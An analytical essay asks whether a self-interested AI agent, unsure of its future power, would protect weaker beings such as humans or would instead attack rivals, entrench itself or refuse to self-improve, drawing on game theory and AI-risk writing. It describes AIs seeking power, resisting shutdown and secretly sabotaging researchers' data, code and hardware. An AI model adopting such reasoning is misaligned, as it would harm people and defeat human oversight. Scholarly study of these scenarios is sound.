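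The toy model gives a normal curve because it adds up many small, independent shocks. A botched rewrite or a stolen program could do more damage in a day than years of ordinary bad luck, and that makes the tail heavier. A would struggle to find out how heavy, because it has only its own unfinished contest to study. Under the Cauchy curve, the chance of ending up more than 56 units below the centre is about 0.6%, so even an agent that could study 100 contests like its own would probably not see a fall that bad.

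The cost may also change as the cut-off falls. If weaker beings need less, c might halve with every halving of power. If b/c is 100 at the centre, the cut-off under the normal curve then drops from 2.7 to 4.4 standard deviations below the centre. Under the Cauchy curve, A never reaches a cut-off, because the cost shrinks faster than the risk. But weak beings can be numerous, and some have needs that are costly to meet. Humans, for example, need a breathable atmosphere, and preserving it might conflict with A's other plans.

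### A rule for members only

A could back a rule that protects the five present agents and their successors, however weak they become, rather than one that selects whom to protect by their power. This rule would protect A after a fall of any size without requiring it to give up anything for outsiders. So a heavy tail on its own doesn't give A a reason to protect humans.

Bukatin replies that the criteria for whose interests count may change. He explains in a footnote to *Exploring non-anthropocentric aspects of AI existential safety* that every member of a privileged group then risks being dropped from it, whereas a rule that covers all sentient beings has no such group. Even a 2% chance of exclusion in each round of redesign comes to 64% over 50 rounds.

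The members-only rule also has a weakness that Bukatin doesn't mention. An agent built ten years from now won't be on the list, and it may become the strongest of all. It would have little reason to keep a rule that doesn't protect it. A therefore needs a rule that newcomers will want to keep, which means protecting any being that might one day be strong. This group is wider than the present five. It excludes hens, but it might include humans if they could still build powerful agents or become powerful themselves.

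The wider rule isn't as safe as Bukatin suggests, because "sentient" is also a criterion that can exclude agents. *In the infinite game there is no win condition*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether beating a chess program is morally equivalent to torture, since the program has to represent losing pieces as bad. If nobody can settle that question, the strong agents of the future could decide that A's unfamiliar successor doesn't feel anything and exclude it without changing the rule. The rule also doesn't protect A itself if A isn't sentient.

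Bukatin's 2024 version protects individuals whether or not they are sentient, but "individual" is no easier to define. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that if somebody copies a neural network, there may now be two AIs or still only one. For their own purposes, they count any amount of powerful machinery as a single AI as long as it doesn't seriously compete with itself. By that definition, a thousand copies of A that work together are one individual, and a rule that guarantees each individual a home might let the strong delete 999 of them.

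A list of named programs and their recorded descendants leaves less to interpretation, because nobody can change which programs were on it at the start. Descent can still be disputed when agents merge or copy parts of one another.

The strong also gain more by abandoning a wide rule than a narrow one. In the earlier example, A has a 5% chance of ending up weak and loses 100 if it is then unprotected. If widening the rule to all sentient beings would raise A's chance of protection from 85% to 90%, the change is worth 0.25 to A. A bears the extra burden in the 95% of cases where it stays strong, so widening the rule benefits A only if that burden is below about 0.26. The possibility that the criteria will shift therefore justifies the wider rule only if the expected gain in protection exceeds the expected burden.

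### Hens, dodos and mice

Other agents might also judge A by how it treats the very weak. Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2023) use this argument in *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, an open letter to a future AI. They warn that if the AI kills humans and takes their possessions, other AIs may see that as a breach of property rights and stop trusting it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs that respect each other's property are unlikely to respect ours. If you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't conclude that he was a thief. AIs could likewise always respect each other's property and never ours, without contradiction. Two AIs that agree to leave each other's property alone need not also agree that most of the Earth belongs to humans. People never recognised the property rights of dodos, and until fairly recently often ignored those of people from other cultures.

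Human law protects some animals, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it does so according to human values and tastes. Like the orangutan campaigners, supporters of these laws act because they care about the animals, whereas the insurance argument is meant to work for an agent that doesn't care.

A huge difference in power doesn't always leave the weaker side unprotected. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of bees. People could eradicate bees, which are sometimes a nuisance and occasionally dangerous, but since they came to understand pollination they have had a selfish reason to keep bees alive and even defend them. The bees' protection depends on their usefulness, so it would end if someone invented a cheaper way to pollinate crops. Salib and Goldstein similarly rest their hopes for humans on the gains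 from trade. When a reader asked them whether AIs with property rights would soon own all the property, they referred to their analysis of whether AIs will have a long-term interest in trading with humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AIs to have better ways of trusting one another than watching how they treat third parties. AIs might inspect each other's minds, or redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy. Two AIs could oversee the construction of a third that both trust to represent their joint interests. Humans couldn't take part in such deals, because they are unlikely to be able to design a trustworthy mind or to tell an honest proposal from one that will cheat them.

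This objection weakens the insurance argument more than the hen does. If A can check B's program, it can make an agreement directly with B that protects only the two of them. If A and B replace themselves with a joint successor, neither has to worry about falling behind the other again, and outsiders get only what the joint successor wants them to have. Present neural networks are too opaque for much of this, so A and B might have to rely on general rules for a while. But a reason that holds only until agents can check each other's programs is a poor basis for a rule meant to survive many rounds of redesign.

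In another example, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose founders put ordinary mice in charge. The mice make decisions by running over a board with options written on it. By law, they own most of the property, and the human residents must use it for the mice's benefit. Nobody could predict when the humans would revolt, but they would very likely end up with almost all the power.

Mice could not expect to keep governing a city of humans, and this comparison is a good argument against expecting humans to stay in charge of much stronger AIs or to go on owning most of the planet. A protective rule would require less of the stronger party. The human residents could let the mice live in a park with little sacrifice, and that arrangement might last much longer than a mouse government. It would still need somebody who wanted it, which can't be taken for granted, since most real cities pay people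 to kill mice.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that there will be a society of AIs. One AI might dominate all its rivals, or several might merge to avoid the losses from competing. They consider this hard to predict and don't claim that a single AI will necessarily win.

### Judges nobody has seen

There may be beings as far above A as A is above a hen, though everything so far assumes that A's rivals are the agents around it. If such beings exist, A is already very weak, even without a heavy-tailed curve or a run of bad luck. Suppose A puts the chance that they exist at 1%, and b is 10,000 times c. The expected benefit to A of protecting hens would then be 100 times c, provided that protecting them led those beings to protect A.

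Several people have written letters to future AIs based on this idea. Chakrabarti (2025) revised the appeal by Miller and colleagues and describes an earlier letter by Alexey Turchin. Turchin hoped to persuade even a "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI that cares only about making paperclips. He argued that this AI would serve its own interests by preserving humans and spending a tiny part of its resources on behaving as a benevolent AI would.

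Miller and colleagues suggest that the AI reading their letter may be in a computer simulation. If humans build AI that shares their values, their descendants might run a vast number of simulations of the period when it happened, for research or even as video games. An AI that seems to be living through that period should therefore suspect that it is in one of these simulations. Somebody may be watching to see whether it destroys humanity, and may treat it accordingly. Miller and colleagues promise to be kind to any superintelligence that treats humanity with respect, if they ever have power over it, but they can't promise that anyone else will.

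Their other possible judges are aliens. An AI that travels far enough may meet a powerful civilisation, perhaps a biological one, which could decide whether to trust it based on how it treated humans. Aliens might already be watching the Earth. According to the letter, any watchers evidently don't object to biological life, since it still exists here, but they might object to somebody turning the planet into paperclips. This is weak evidence, because watchers who tolerate life may not intervene to protect it, and none visibly did when the dodo went extinct.

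These arguments are attractive because a small probability seems to be enough. In a debate under *Alignment by default*, a post about simulations, one participant claims that even a fairly low prior probability of being simulated would stop a superintelligence from risking misbehaviour. But this conclusion follows only if the simulators would punish the same behaviour that we would.

Let r be the chance that some stronger being exists and will treat A better because A protected the weak, and let s be the chance that one exists and will treat A worse for the same reason. If the stakes are b either way, A should protect the weak on this ground only if

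$$(r - s)\,b > c$$

So r − s replaces q, and unlike q for a vote or a treaty, it can easily be negative. Suppose b is a million times c and r is 0.1%. Then protecting the weak is worth 100 times c to A if s is 0.09%, but does A harm worth 100 times c if s is 0.11%. A difference of 0.02 percentage points in an estimate of what unknown beings want reverses the decision.

Some possible judges would want something else. A commenter on *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Shoggoth* argues that an AI has no reason to assume that its simulators are human or have similar goals. The simulators may have put humans in the simulation as obstacles, to see how the AI deals with them. The commenter adds that the AI's best clue to what its creator wants is what the AI itself wants. Another participant replies that the simulator might be a more powerful descendant of the AI, but it is no clearer what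 a descendant would reward.

*Our Reality*, an essay about who might be running such a simulation, proposes a paperclip maximizer that is expanding through the cosmos. It runs a huge number of simulated histories to learn what kinds of superintelligence evolved life tends to produce, and isn't looking for kindness. To save computing power, it has probably left out most of the detail, so many of the people in the simulation may not be conscious. An AI that believed this would have less reason to protect the people around it.

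*Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation* makes no moral appeal, because it accepts that nothing will change the maximizer's goal. It argues instead that living humans would be useful to the maximizer, for example by noticing blind spots in its thinking. Humans' protection would then depend on their usefulness, as the bees' does.

Miller and colleagues point out that an AI that spares humanity can change its mind later, whereas one that destroys humanity may find it difficult or impossible to bring back. This is one reason to think that sparing the weak is safer for an agent that knows nothing about its judges. But it is only a reason to wait, and it weakens as the agent learns more. A reader who answered the letter in the role of an AI likewise warned humans not to expect its current uncertainty to save them for long. Another reader worried that such arguments might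 persuade an AI to keep humans alive without giving it any reason to make their lives worth living.

In 2018, the blogger Scott Alexander proposed a version without a judge. Heinen (2022) recounts in *Universes Out of Sync* that Alexander imagined powerful AIs across many universes agreeing to help the weak, because each of them is weak in some other situation. The AIs could not communicate, so the pact depends on treating the choices of similar agents as linked, which only some decision theories allow. On Heinen's account, the pact would also cover mortal beings that could contribute their intelligence to it in the future. This might include humans, who can build AIs, but not hens, which can't contribute anything.

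Chakrabarti adds an argument about stronger beings that A itself creates. However powerful A becomes, the speed of light limits its control over agents it sends far away. Their goals may drift, and they may become able and willing to harm A. If A spares the humans who created it, it helps establish a norm that agents don't eliminate their creators. A's creations might follow this norm because they too will have creations that could harm them.

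This gives humans a place in the rule that doesn't depend on their power, since they will always be the creators of the first such agents. But the chain could easily break, because an agent that never expects to build anything stronger than itself has no use for the norm, and A can't be sure that its own creations won't include one. The chain also depends on those creations learning the norm from A's example, but A could instead write it directly into their code and leave humans out. Chakrabarti concedes in a footnote that intuitions about norms come from human conditions, such as short lives and similar minds, and probably won't apply to an advanced AI without significant changes.

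## How the same uncertainty can favour attack, entrenchment or refusing to improve

A could deal with the risk of becoming weak by supporting a protective rule, but it could also destroy B while it still can, stop B from catching up, or refuse any change that might produce a dangerous successor. The insurance argument compares protecting others with doing nothing. If A has a better option than doing nothing, protection has to be better than that option too.

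### Attacking before the balance shifts

Suppose all the computing time the shared hardware will ever provide is worth 1. If A attacks B today, A has an 80% chance of winning all of it, and the fight reduces A's payoff by 0.2 whether A wins or loses. The expected value of attacking is therefore 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Suppose A expects B to overtake it when half of that value has been used up. Until then A can keep 90% of the computing time, which is worth 0.45. Afterwards A would have only a 30% chance of winning a war, so fighting would get it 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 of what remains. B can therefore leave A with 10%, worth another 0.05, and A will accept it. Waiting is worth 0.5 in total, so A attacks.

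Both agents could do better with a pact than with war. If war also lowers B's payoff by 0.2, an attack leaves B with 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 on average. Suppose B promises to leave A with 40% of the computing time after overtaking it. If B keeps this promise, A gets 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.65 and B gets 0.35, so both prefer the pact to war. But once B is stronger, it can take 90% instead of 60% without a fight, and A already knows this. If a broken pact would leave A with 0.5, A should accept the pact only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to keep it.

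Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes it for states that have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. In his model, the weaker side grows stronger after one period and then sets the terms. Let p₁ be B's chance of winning a war now and p₂ its chance in every later period. Let δ be how much a period counts compared with the one before it, and c what a war costs A, measured in periods of computing time. A attacks if

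$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c\,(1-\delta)^2$$

The formula compares war with the best offer B can credibly make, which is everything in the first period and just enough to prevent a war after that. In the example, δ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.2 and p₂ is 0.7. The periods are together worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so if war wastes a fifth of the total, c is 0.4. The left side is 0.15 and the right side is 0.10, so A attacks. Even if B gave up all its computing time until it overtook A, waiting would give A only 0.55 of the total, which is less than it expects from war. If B's later chance of winning were 60% or less, B could offer A enough to prevent a war.

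This can happen even when A and B agree about who is stronger and know each other's aims, as they do in Fearon's model. A doesn't have to fear a later attack by B, because the peace terms B will be able to impose are reason enough to fight now. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian power. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans without attacking anyone, and no one could have enforced an earlier promise not to. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war but doubts that it caused the war by itself.

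### How fast and how likely the shift must be

The example assumes that B will set the terms once it is ahead. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a stricter condition, under which war follows no matter who sets the terms. Let M_A(t) and M_B(t) be what each agent could secure by fighting at time t, and V the value of everything at stake. Fighting breaks out if

$$\delta M_B(t+1) - M_B(t) > V - [M_A(t) + M_B(t)]$$

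The left side is the shift in power towards B, and the right side is what the two agents save by not fighting. The next table gives the most A could get by waiting. A should compare this with the 0.6 it gets by attacking.

| Share of the value that comes before B overtakes A | B sets the later terms | A sets the later terms |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| A tenth | 0.19 | 0.55 |

A deal is possible if the shift is slow and A still has some bargaining power later. A fast shift rules out a deal because B becomes strong enough to break its promises before it has had enough time to compensate A. Agents that can rewrite themselves might overtake one another much faster than countries do.

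These figures treat B's rise as certain, although Powell notes that the general condition also allows random shifts. If B never overtakes A, A keeps 90% of the computing time permanently, so waiting is worth 0.9. A should therefore attack only if it thinks B is more than 75% likely to overtake it. When only a tenth of the value comes before the change, the threshold falls to 42%. So a confident forecast of A's decline is a stronger reason to attack than not knowing who will lead. If A is uncertain, it may do better to watch B and attack only if B starts to catch up, provided A would get enough warning.

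Uncertainty about who is stronger *today* can cause a war in another way. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 80% and B puts its own at 75%. After subtracting the losses it expects from war, A wants at least 0.6 of what they are dividing and B wants at least 0.55, which together exceed the whole. B could explain why it is strong, but a weak agent would claim the same, and details of B's plans would help A to defeat them. Fearon gives the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 as an example. Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chance at 50% if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians without giving away part of its advantage.

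A large enough advantage from striking first can also make peace impossible, even if neither agent is gaining power relative to the other. If A wins 80% of the time when it attacks first but only 30% when B does, then A needs a share of 0.6 to keep the peace and B needs 0.5, which add up to more than the whole. Repeated dealings don't help, because a destroyed agent can't retaliate. Fearon thinks advantages this extreme seldom cause wars between states, since Europe's armies had the same weapons before July 1914 and had stayed at peace. His argument is less reassuring for agents that might be able to disable a rival's computers in seconds.

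Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) point out in *The Armed Peace* that the theory doesn't specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. If B survives the war and can improve again, A faces the same problem again. A program is also easy to copy, so A might destroy B's hardware and miss a copy stored elsewhere. If one victory in five failed for this reason and A then lost everything, its chance of a lasting victory would be 64%, and attacking would be worth 0.44, less than waiting.

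### Locking in a lead

A could try to keep its lead without a war by blocking B's access to new hardware or by fixing the rules so that only A can change them. This is entrenchment, and it can directly reduce A's uncertainty about keeping its lead. If the shocks to that lead become small enough, A has almost no use for insurance, as the toy model showed.

Powell shows that political parties have a similar incentive. A party that may lose power can insulate its policies from its successors, even if this makes government work less well. Leaders may also turn down investments that would benefit everyone but make the leaders themselves less likely to stay in office.

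Suppose that under open rules A and B are equally likely to lead, and the leader gets 80% of the computing time. A then expects 0.5. If A freezes the rules, slower progress reduces the total value from 1 to 0.8, but A's chance of leading rises to 90%. A now expects

$$0.8 \times (0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2) \approx 0.59$$

A gains by freezing the rules even though this destroys a fifth of the total. B's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.21, so B would promise A 0.65 to keep the rules open. But A would have the same reason as before to doubt the promise.

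Blocking B also carries a risk that this sum omits. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that in Fearon's and Powell's models, a rising state keeps the peace so that it can go on rising. If A stops B's growth, B loses that reason for restraint and may attack while it still can. Even states that expect to grow sometimes attack. Monteiro and Debs count Germany and Japan in the Second World War among the weak but rising states that did so.

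A protective rule can also be a form of entrenchment. A rule against taking anyone's hardware protects A's large share as well as B's small one. A may support such a rule because it expects to stay rich, whereas in the insurance argument A supports it because it might not.

### Omohundro's drives

Entrenchment may be attractive to agents with very different aims. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He illustrates them in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, with a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot can't play if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It will also protect its goal, because a version of itself that wanted something else would play less chess. Space,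 time, matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, so it will try to get more of them, and its goal includes no concern for whom it hurts.

By this reasoning, A has reason to want B's hardware even if it is sure of staying ahead. But a drive is only one consideration. The chess robot also has reason to avoid a war that might destroy it, so wanting resources doesn't settle whether it should attack its rivals, block them or make a pact with them.

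Omohundro mentions an exception to goal protection that could help A and B avoid a war. Carl Shulman suggested to him that an agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals and reveal those goals to its rivals. The agent would then punish anyone who harmed it, even if doing so left it worse off, and rivals who knew this might leave it alone.

This could work because, in Fearon's model, a declining side that could commit itself to fight later would lose less bargaining power and might not need to attack now. Suppose A makes itself want revenge so much that it will fight unless B leaves it 40% of the computing time. Once B is ahead, it would get 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 of what remains by fighting and 0.6 by honouring the pact, so it keeps its promise and A gets its 0.65 without an attack. But B may misread A's goals or doubt that they are genuine, and A will then start a war that it has a 70% chance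 of losing.

### Why an AI might refuse to improve

Omohundro thinks trying to stop capable systems from improving themselves is hopeless, because a better algorithm helps a system for the rest of its existence. A system designed to hate changing its own code might build another program to do the work instead. But he adds that a change that subtly altered a system's goals would be very bad by its present standards, so the system would want to understand itself thoroughly before making changes.

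Salib thinks the danger from a more capable AI would usually be enough to stop an AI from improving itself. People fear advanced AI because a very capable system could have any goal, most goals give it reasons to seek power and resources, and nobody knows how to make it share its creator's goals. These reasons also apply when the creator is an AI. In Salib's example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more capable AI to collect steel, and the new AI starts to dismantle the hardware its creator runs on.

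Giving the successor the same goal may not help. If the first AI wants to maximise the number of paper clips that *it* makes, a successor with an exact copy of that goal will want to maximise its own output, so the two will compete. Training can also produce a goal that nobody chose. An AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal, while its successor, trained on the same reward, comes to value casting it. The programmers would consider the successor an improvement, but the first AI would think it was wasting metal.

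Researchers have seen AI systems learn the wrong goal in this way. One system learned to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting all of them, even those it couldn't use.

A avoids much of this problem if it can write its goals directly into its successor's code, as long as it remembers that "my hardware" will mean something different to the successor.

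In an earlier version of the argument, an AI with goals its makers didn't intend has extra evidence that the problem is hard, because its makers failed to solve it. It must also expect each successor to face the same problem. But a simple goal might survive redesign better than human values would.

### The order in which abilities arise

According to Salib, whether an AI refuses to improve depends on when it becomes able to improve itself, to recognise the danger, and to align a successor, meaning to make it share the AI's goals.

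| Order of the abilities | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves for a while, then pauses until it can align a successor |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without pausing |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can improve itself |
| Align, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can |

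Salib thinks "recognise, improve, align" is by far the most likely order. To improve itself on purpose, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might pursue them differently. This understanding is nearly enough to recognise the danger, but improvement also requires advanced research skills. Alignment should come last because a capable successor that shares the AI's goals is only one of many it could build. He predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide.

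The ranking is plausible, but agents don't always avoid dangers they recognise. Many people build advanced AI despite believing it could be catastrophic. Salib also accepts that people might use narrow AI tools that don't understand their own goals to make other AI systems more capable. His prediction is therefore about what AIs would choose, and people could push past the plateau without those AIs' cooperation.

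### Safe changes and impatient rivals

An AI could improve itself without building a successor it can't control. It could buy faster processors, gather better data, or attach a separate program for arithmetic. It could also run temporary copies of itself that delete themselves after finishing a task. Each small gain might help it check the next change, so it could become much more capable before it had to risk altering its goals.

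Salib doubts that even the simplest of these changes are entirely safe. Running much faster changes an AI's costs and opportunities, which may change its priorities, and many copies working together can behave in ways that none of them intended. The ability to reverse a change is also less useful than it seems, because a version with altered goals won't choose to restore its old ones. A would need something outside the new version to compare the two versions and restore the old one if necessary. These are reasons for A to test each change carefully, but they don't show that it should refuse them all.

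Competition is a bigger problem for Salib's argument, because an agent that insists on proof can be overtaken by one that doesn't. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that competing AIs may have less reason for caution than competing countries do. Two countries might each prefer the other's victory to an AI that nobody controls, since people want broadly similar things. But if A and B are competing AIs, and B's goals are as strange to A as a failed successor's would be, A loses little by risking a failed successor.

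Suppose improving keeps A ahead of B, which is worth 0.9 to A, but has a 20% chance of changing A's goals so badly that the future is worth nothing to it. Improving is then worth 0.72. Refusing is worth 0.9 if B also refuses and 0.5 if B goes ahead. A should refuse only if it thinks B is more than 55% likely to refuse too.

Salib replies that AIs may be better than people at agreeing to stop. They might be able to show each other their code, and there might be very few of them at first. The first AI able to improve itself would have no others to coordinate with. But people would probably go on building more, and Salib suggests that the existing AIs might secretly prevent this by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. This sabotage would turn the AIs' refusal to improve into entrenchment, and they would have a further motive for it because people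 tend to switch off old models once they have better ones.

If every agent stopped improving, their ranks would change much less. A would then have less reason to attack B, but also less reason to support a protective rule as insurance.

### When protection is the better choice

A pact beats an attack if

$$kH + (1-k)L > w - c$$

where k is the chance that B keeps the pact, H is what the pact is worth to A if B keeps it, and L is what it is worth if B doesn't. On the right, w is A's chance of victory and c is now the cost of war as a share of everything at stake. The table keeps H at 0.65 and L at 0.5 and changes the other numbers one at a time.

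| Situation | Value of attacking | k must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 0.60 | 67% |
| War costs A 0.25 | 0.55 | 33% |
| A has a 90% chance of victory | 0.70 | No value is high enough |
| A must defeat two rivals in turn | 0.44 | Any value is high enough |

If the expected losses from war rise slightly, A needs only half as much trust in B, but if A's chance of victory rises slightly, the pact becomes useless even if A is certain that B will keep it. B would then have to offer more, or limit its own growth so that A had less to fear. Fearon notes that European states sometimes did something similar when they won territory, by letting their rivals make compensating gains.

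The pact is better than entrenchment, which was worth 0.59, only if it is more than about 61% likely to hold. That threshold falls if blocking B might provoke a war. Refusing to improve is worth more than the pact if B also refuses, but less if B keeps improving, so A again has to judge whether B will cooperate.

More rivals make an attack less attractive, because A has to defeat all of them or risk being too damaged to resist the survivors. With an 80% chance of beating each of four rivals in turn, A would have a 41% chance of beating them all, and even at the original cost of 0.2, the attempt would be worth only 0.21. More rivals also make it more likely that somebody will overtake A, and harder for A to influence whether a protective rule survives. Protection has its best chance in a group too large for one agent to conquer but small enough for each agent's support to matter. Five agents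 might be about right, since a single vote often decided the outcome in the earlier five-agent example.

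## Planning when one's future standing is unknown

Attacking, signing a pact and refusing to improve can all be parts of a longer plan, which A has to make without knowing what its successors will do or how strong they will be. A can decide now on its actions, decide now on a rule for responding to whatever happens, or leave the choice to a successor.

### Sequences, policies and delegation

A fixed sequence lists A's acts in order, such as buying hardware this year, rewriting its planner next year and expanding the year after. To choose a sequence sensibly, A has to know now that each act will still be a good idea when A is due to do it. Expanding in the third year might be a disaster if B has overtaken A in the second.

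A policy gives an act for each thing A might observe, such as "expand if I lead, and look for allies if I don't". A doesn't need to know which case will arise, but it must have thought of every case that matters and found a good response to each. If A chooses between two acts after observing 20 yes-or-no facts, there are about a million combinations of facts, and the number of possible policies has more than 315,000 digits. A can avoid searching through them all by considering only policies with a few cases. Cases A hasn't imagined are harder to deal with. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a realistic agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes along, so its earlier self can't have made all the decisions.

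Choosing a policy in advance can still be better than deciding each case as it comes. In a card game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability x that the card is high, and Alice loses x² dollars. The rules reward Bob for honest estimates. If Alice decides after looking, she will show a low card, because Bob then says 0 and she loses nothing. But Bob will conclude that any card she hides is high, so hiding a high card costs her a dollar, and she loses 50 cents a game on average. If she visibly commits to never showing her card, Bob says 0.5 every time and she loses only 25 cents. She must then hide a low card even though showing it would save her money. Similarly, a pact to share power requires whichever agent wins to share it even when keeping it would benefit that agent more.

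An agent that delegates leaves the choice to a successor that will know more. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to planning a driving route without planning your steps. The agent doesn't have to foresee the situation or the response, but it needs grounds for trusting the successor's aims and ability, such as a proof that covers every act the successor might take. An agent that trusts its later versions without such grounds may put off a task forever, because each day it can assume that a later version will do it. Demski and Garrabrant call this the procrastination paradox.

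A successor can also choose only among the options it still has. If it has lost its hardware, good judgement won't recover it. A therefore has to do now whatever may be impossible later. It could commit to specific actions as far ahead as its prediction horizon, adopt a short policy for dangers it can identify, and leave the remaining decisions to its successor.

### The value of keeping an option open

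Suppose A can irreversibly rebuild all its hardware for a single purpose. This project gains 10 if A is later strong and loses 20 if A is later weak. A reversible project gains 6 if A is strong and nothing if A is weak, because A can cancel it in time. If p is the chance that A ends up weak, the expected value is 10 − 30p for the irreversible project and 6 − 6p for the reversible one, so the reversible project is better when p exceeds one in six.

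Economists worked out the theory behind this choice for decisions about wild land. The classic paper is Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which one of its authors restates in a simple form in Fisher (1997), *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. An owner can develop the land now, which is permanent, or leave it wild and decide again later, after learning what each use is worth. Let D be the later benefit of development and W the later benefit of leaving the land wild. The option value of waiting is

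$$E[\max(D, W)] - \max(E[D], E[W])$$

The first term is what the owner expects from learning the benefits before choosing. The second is what the owner expects from choosing now based on averages. The difference is never negative, because the owner can always ignore what they learn. The difference also doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk, since the formula works for benefits measured in money.

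Suppose the reversible project would lose 12 if A became weak and couldn't cancel it. If p is 20%, the project is worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 on average without the option to cancel and 4.8 with it, so the option is worth 2.4. If A left the option out of the calculation, it would choose the irreversible project, which is worth 4. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have made this mistake.

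In this example the option is most valuable when p is one third, where the project would only break even without the option. The option's value falls to zero as A becomes certain of either outcome.

The OECD stresses that option value requires the decision-maker to be able to learn more, in addition to uncertainty and irreversibility. If A has only a 50% chance of discovering in time that it is becoming weak, the reversible project loses 6 on average when A is weak, and A should prefer it only if p exceeds 22%. If A never finds out in time, the threshold rises to 33%, above which neither project is worth starting.

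Option value doesn't always favour restraint. If A waits, it keeps the option of sparing B but may lose the option of fighting. Economists face a similar problem with pollution, where delaying controls avoids spending on equipment that can't be resold but allows irreversible damage.

### Sharing the risk before anyone knows who will win

A can also reduce its risk of ending up weak by sharing that risk with a rival that faces it too. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a case in which the United States and China each have a 50% chance of taking control of almost all future resources. The winner would have 10,000 units and the loser one. If both have logarithmic utility, each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them, so the gamble is only as good as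 a guaranteed 100 units, which is two tenfold steps above 1 and two below 10,000. Both would therefore prefer an even split, which would guarantee each side 5,000.

The agreement is so valuable because resources have diminishing returns for both sides. An agent with linear returns values every unit equally, so the gamble is worth 5,000.5 units to it and it is almost indifferent between gambling and splitting. It would want an even split only if the contest used up resources. But it could gain by insuring a rival with logarithmic returns. If it guaranteed that rival 1,000 units and kept 9,000 whoever won, both would be much better off than with the gamble.

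If A and B both have logarithmic returns, the possible gain from a deal depends on how evenly matched they are.

| A's chance of winning | Least A would accept | Least B would accept | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 8,990 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 | None |

Forethought calculates that both sides would prefer an even split to the gamble as long as each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. Even with one chance in a thousand, B could bargain for up to 91 units, but with less than about one chance in 92,000 it would have nothing to offer A. This kind of bargain therefore protects rivals but not animals such as hens, which have essentially no chance of winning.

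The agents have to make the bargain before they know who will win, because afterwards the winner has no selfish reason to share. Information can therefore be harmful if it arrives before people have insured themselves. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Hirshleifer (1971), *The Private and Social Value of Information*, although Jacques Drèze had identified the possibility earlier. In *The Two Faces of Information*, public information helps each agent prepare for a shock by itself but makes it harder for agents to insure one another, so even free and accurate information can leave them worse off overall.

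Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the proposal, argues that deals made in shared ignorance tend to reflect mutual benefit rather than bargaining power. That seems right when the odds are close to even. But if both agents know that A has a 90% chance of winning, B would accept three units, and A could use this to demand nearly everything.

The winner must also keep its promise. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow in proportion, so that each could still hurt the other if it cheated. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly limited defences so that both superpowers would stay vulnerable.

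### Choosing without a probability

These calculations all depend on a probability, and A may have no good way to choose one. Suppose A has a third option, a shelter that yields 2 whether A is strong or weak.

| Option | If A is strong | If A is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible project | 10 | −20 |
| Reversible project | 6 | 0 |
| Shelter | 2 | 2 |

If A's best guess is that it has a 10% chance of ending up weak, the options have expected utilities of 7, 5.4 and 2, and the irreversible project has the highest.

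If A thinks the evidence supports nothing more exact than "between 5% and 40%", it could use imprecise probabilities, which represent its belief by a set of probabilities rather than one. Across that range, the expected value of the irreversible project falls from 8.5 to −2, and that of the reversible project falls from 5.7 to 3.6. The reversible project always beats the shelter, so A can reject the shelter, but neither project beats the other throughout the range. One rule excludes an option only if some other option beats it at every probability in the set, so A may choose either project. A more cautious rule, Γ-maximin, selects the option whose lowest expected value in the range is highest, which is the reversible project.

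The maximin rule, which Rawls's chooser followed, compares only the worst outcomes. These are −20, 0 and 2, so the rule selects the shelter, and would do so even if the chance of weakness were one in a million.

The rules therefore lead A to different decisions for the same payoffs. Troffaes (2007) gives another numerical example of such differences in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that three of the rules for sets of probabilities reduce to expected utility when the set has one member.

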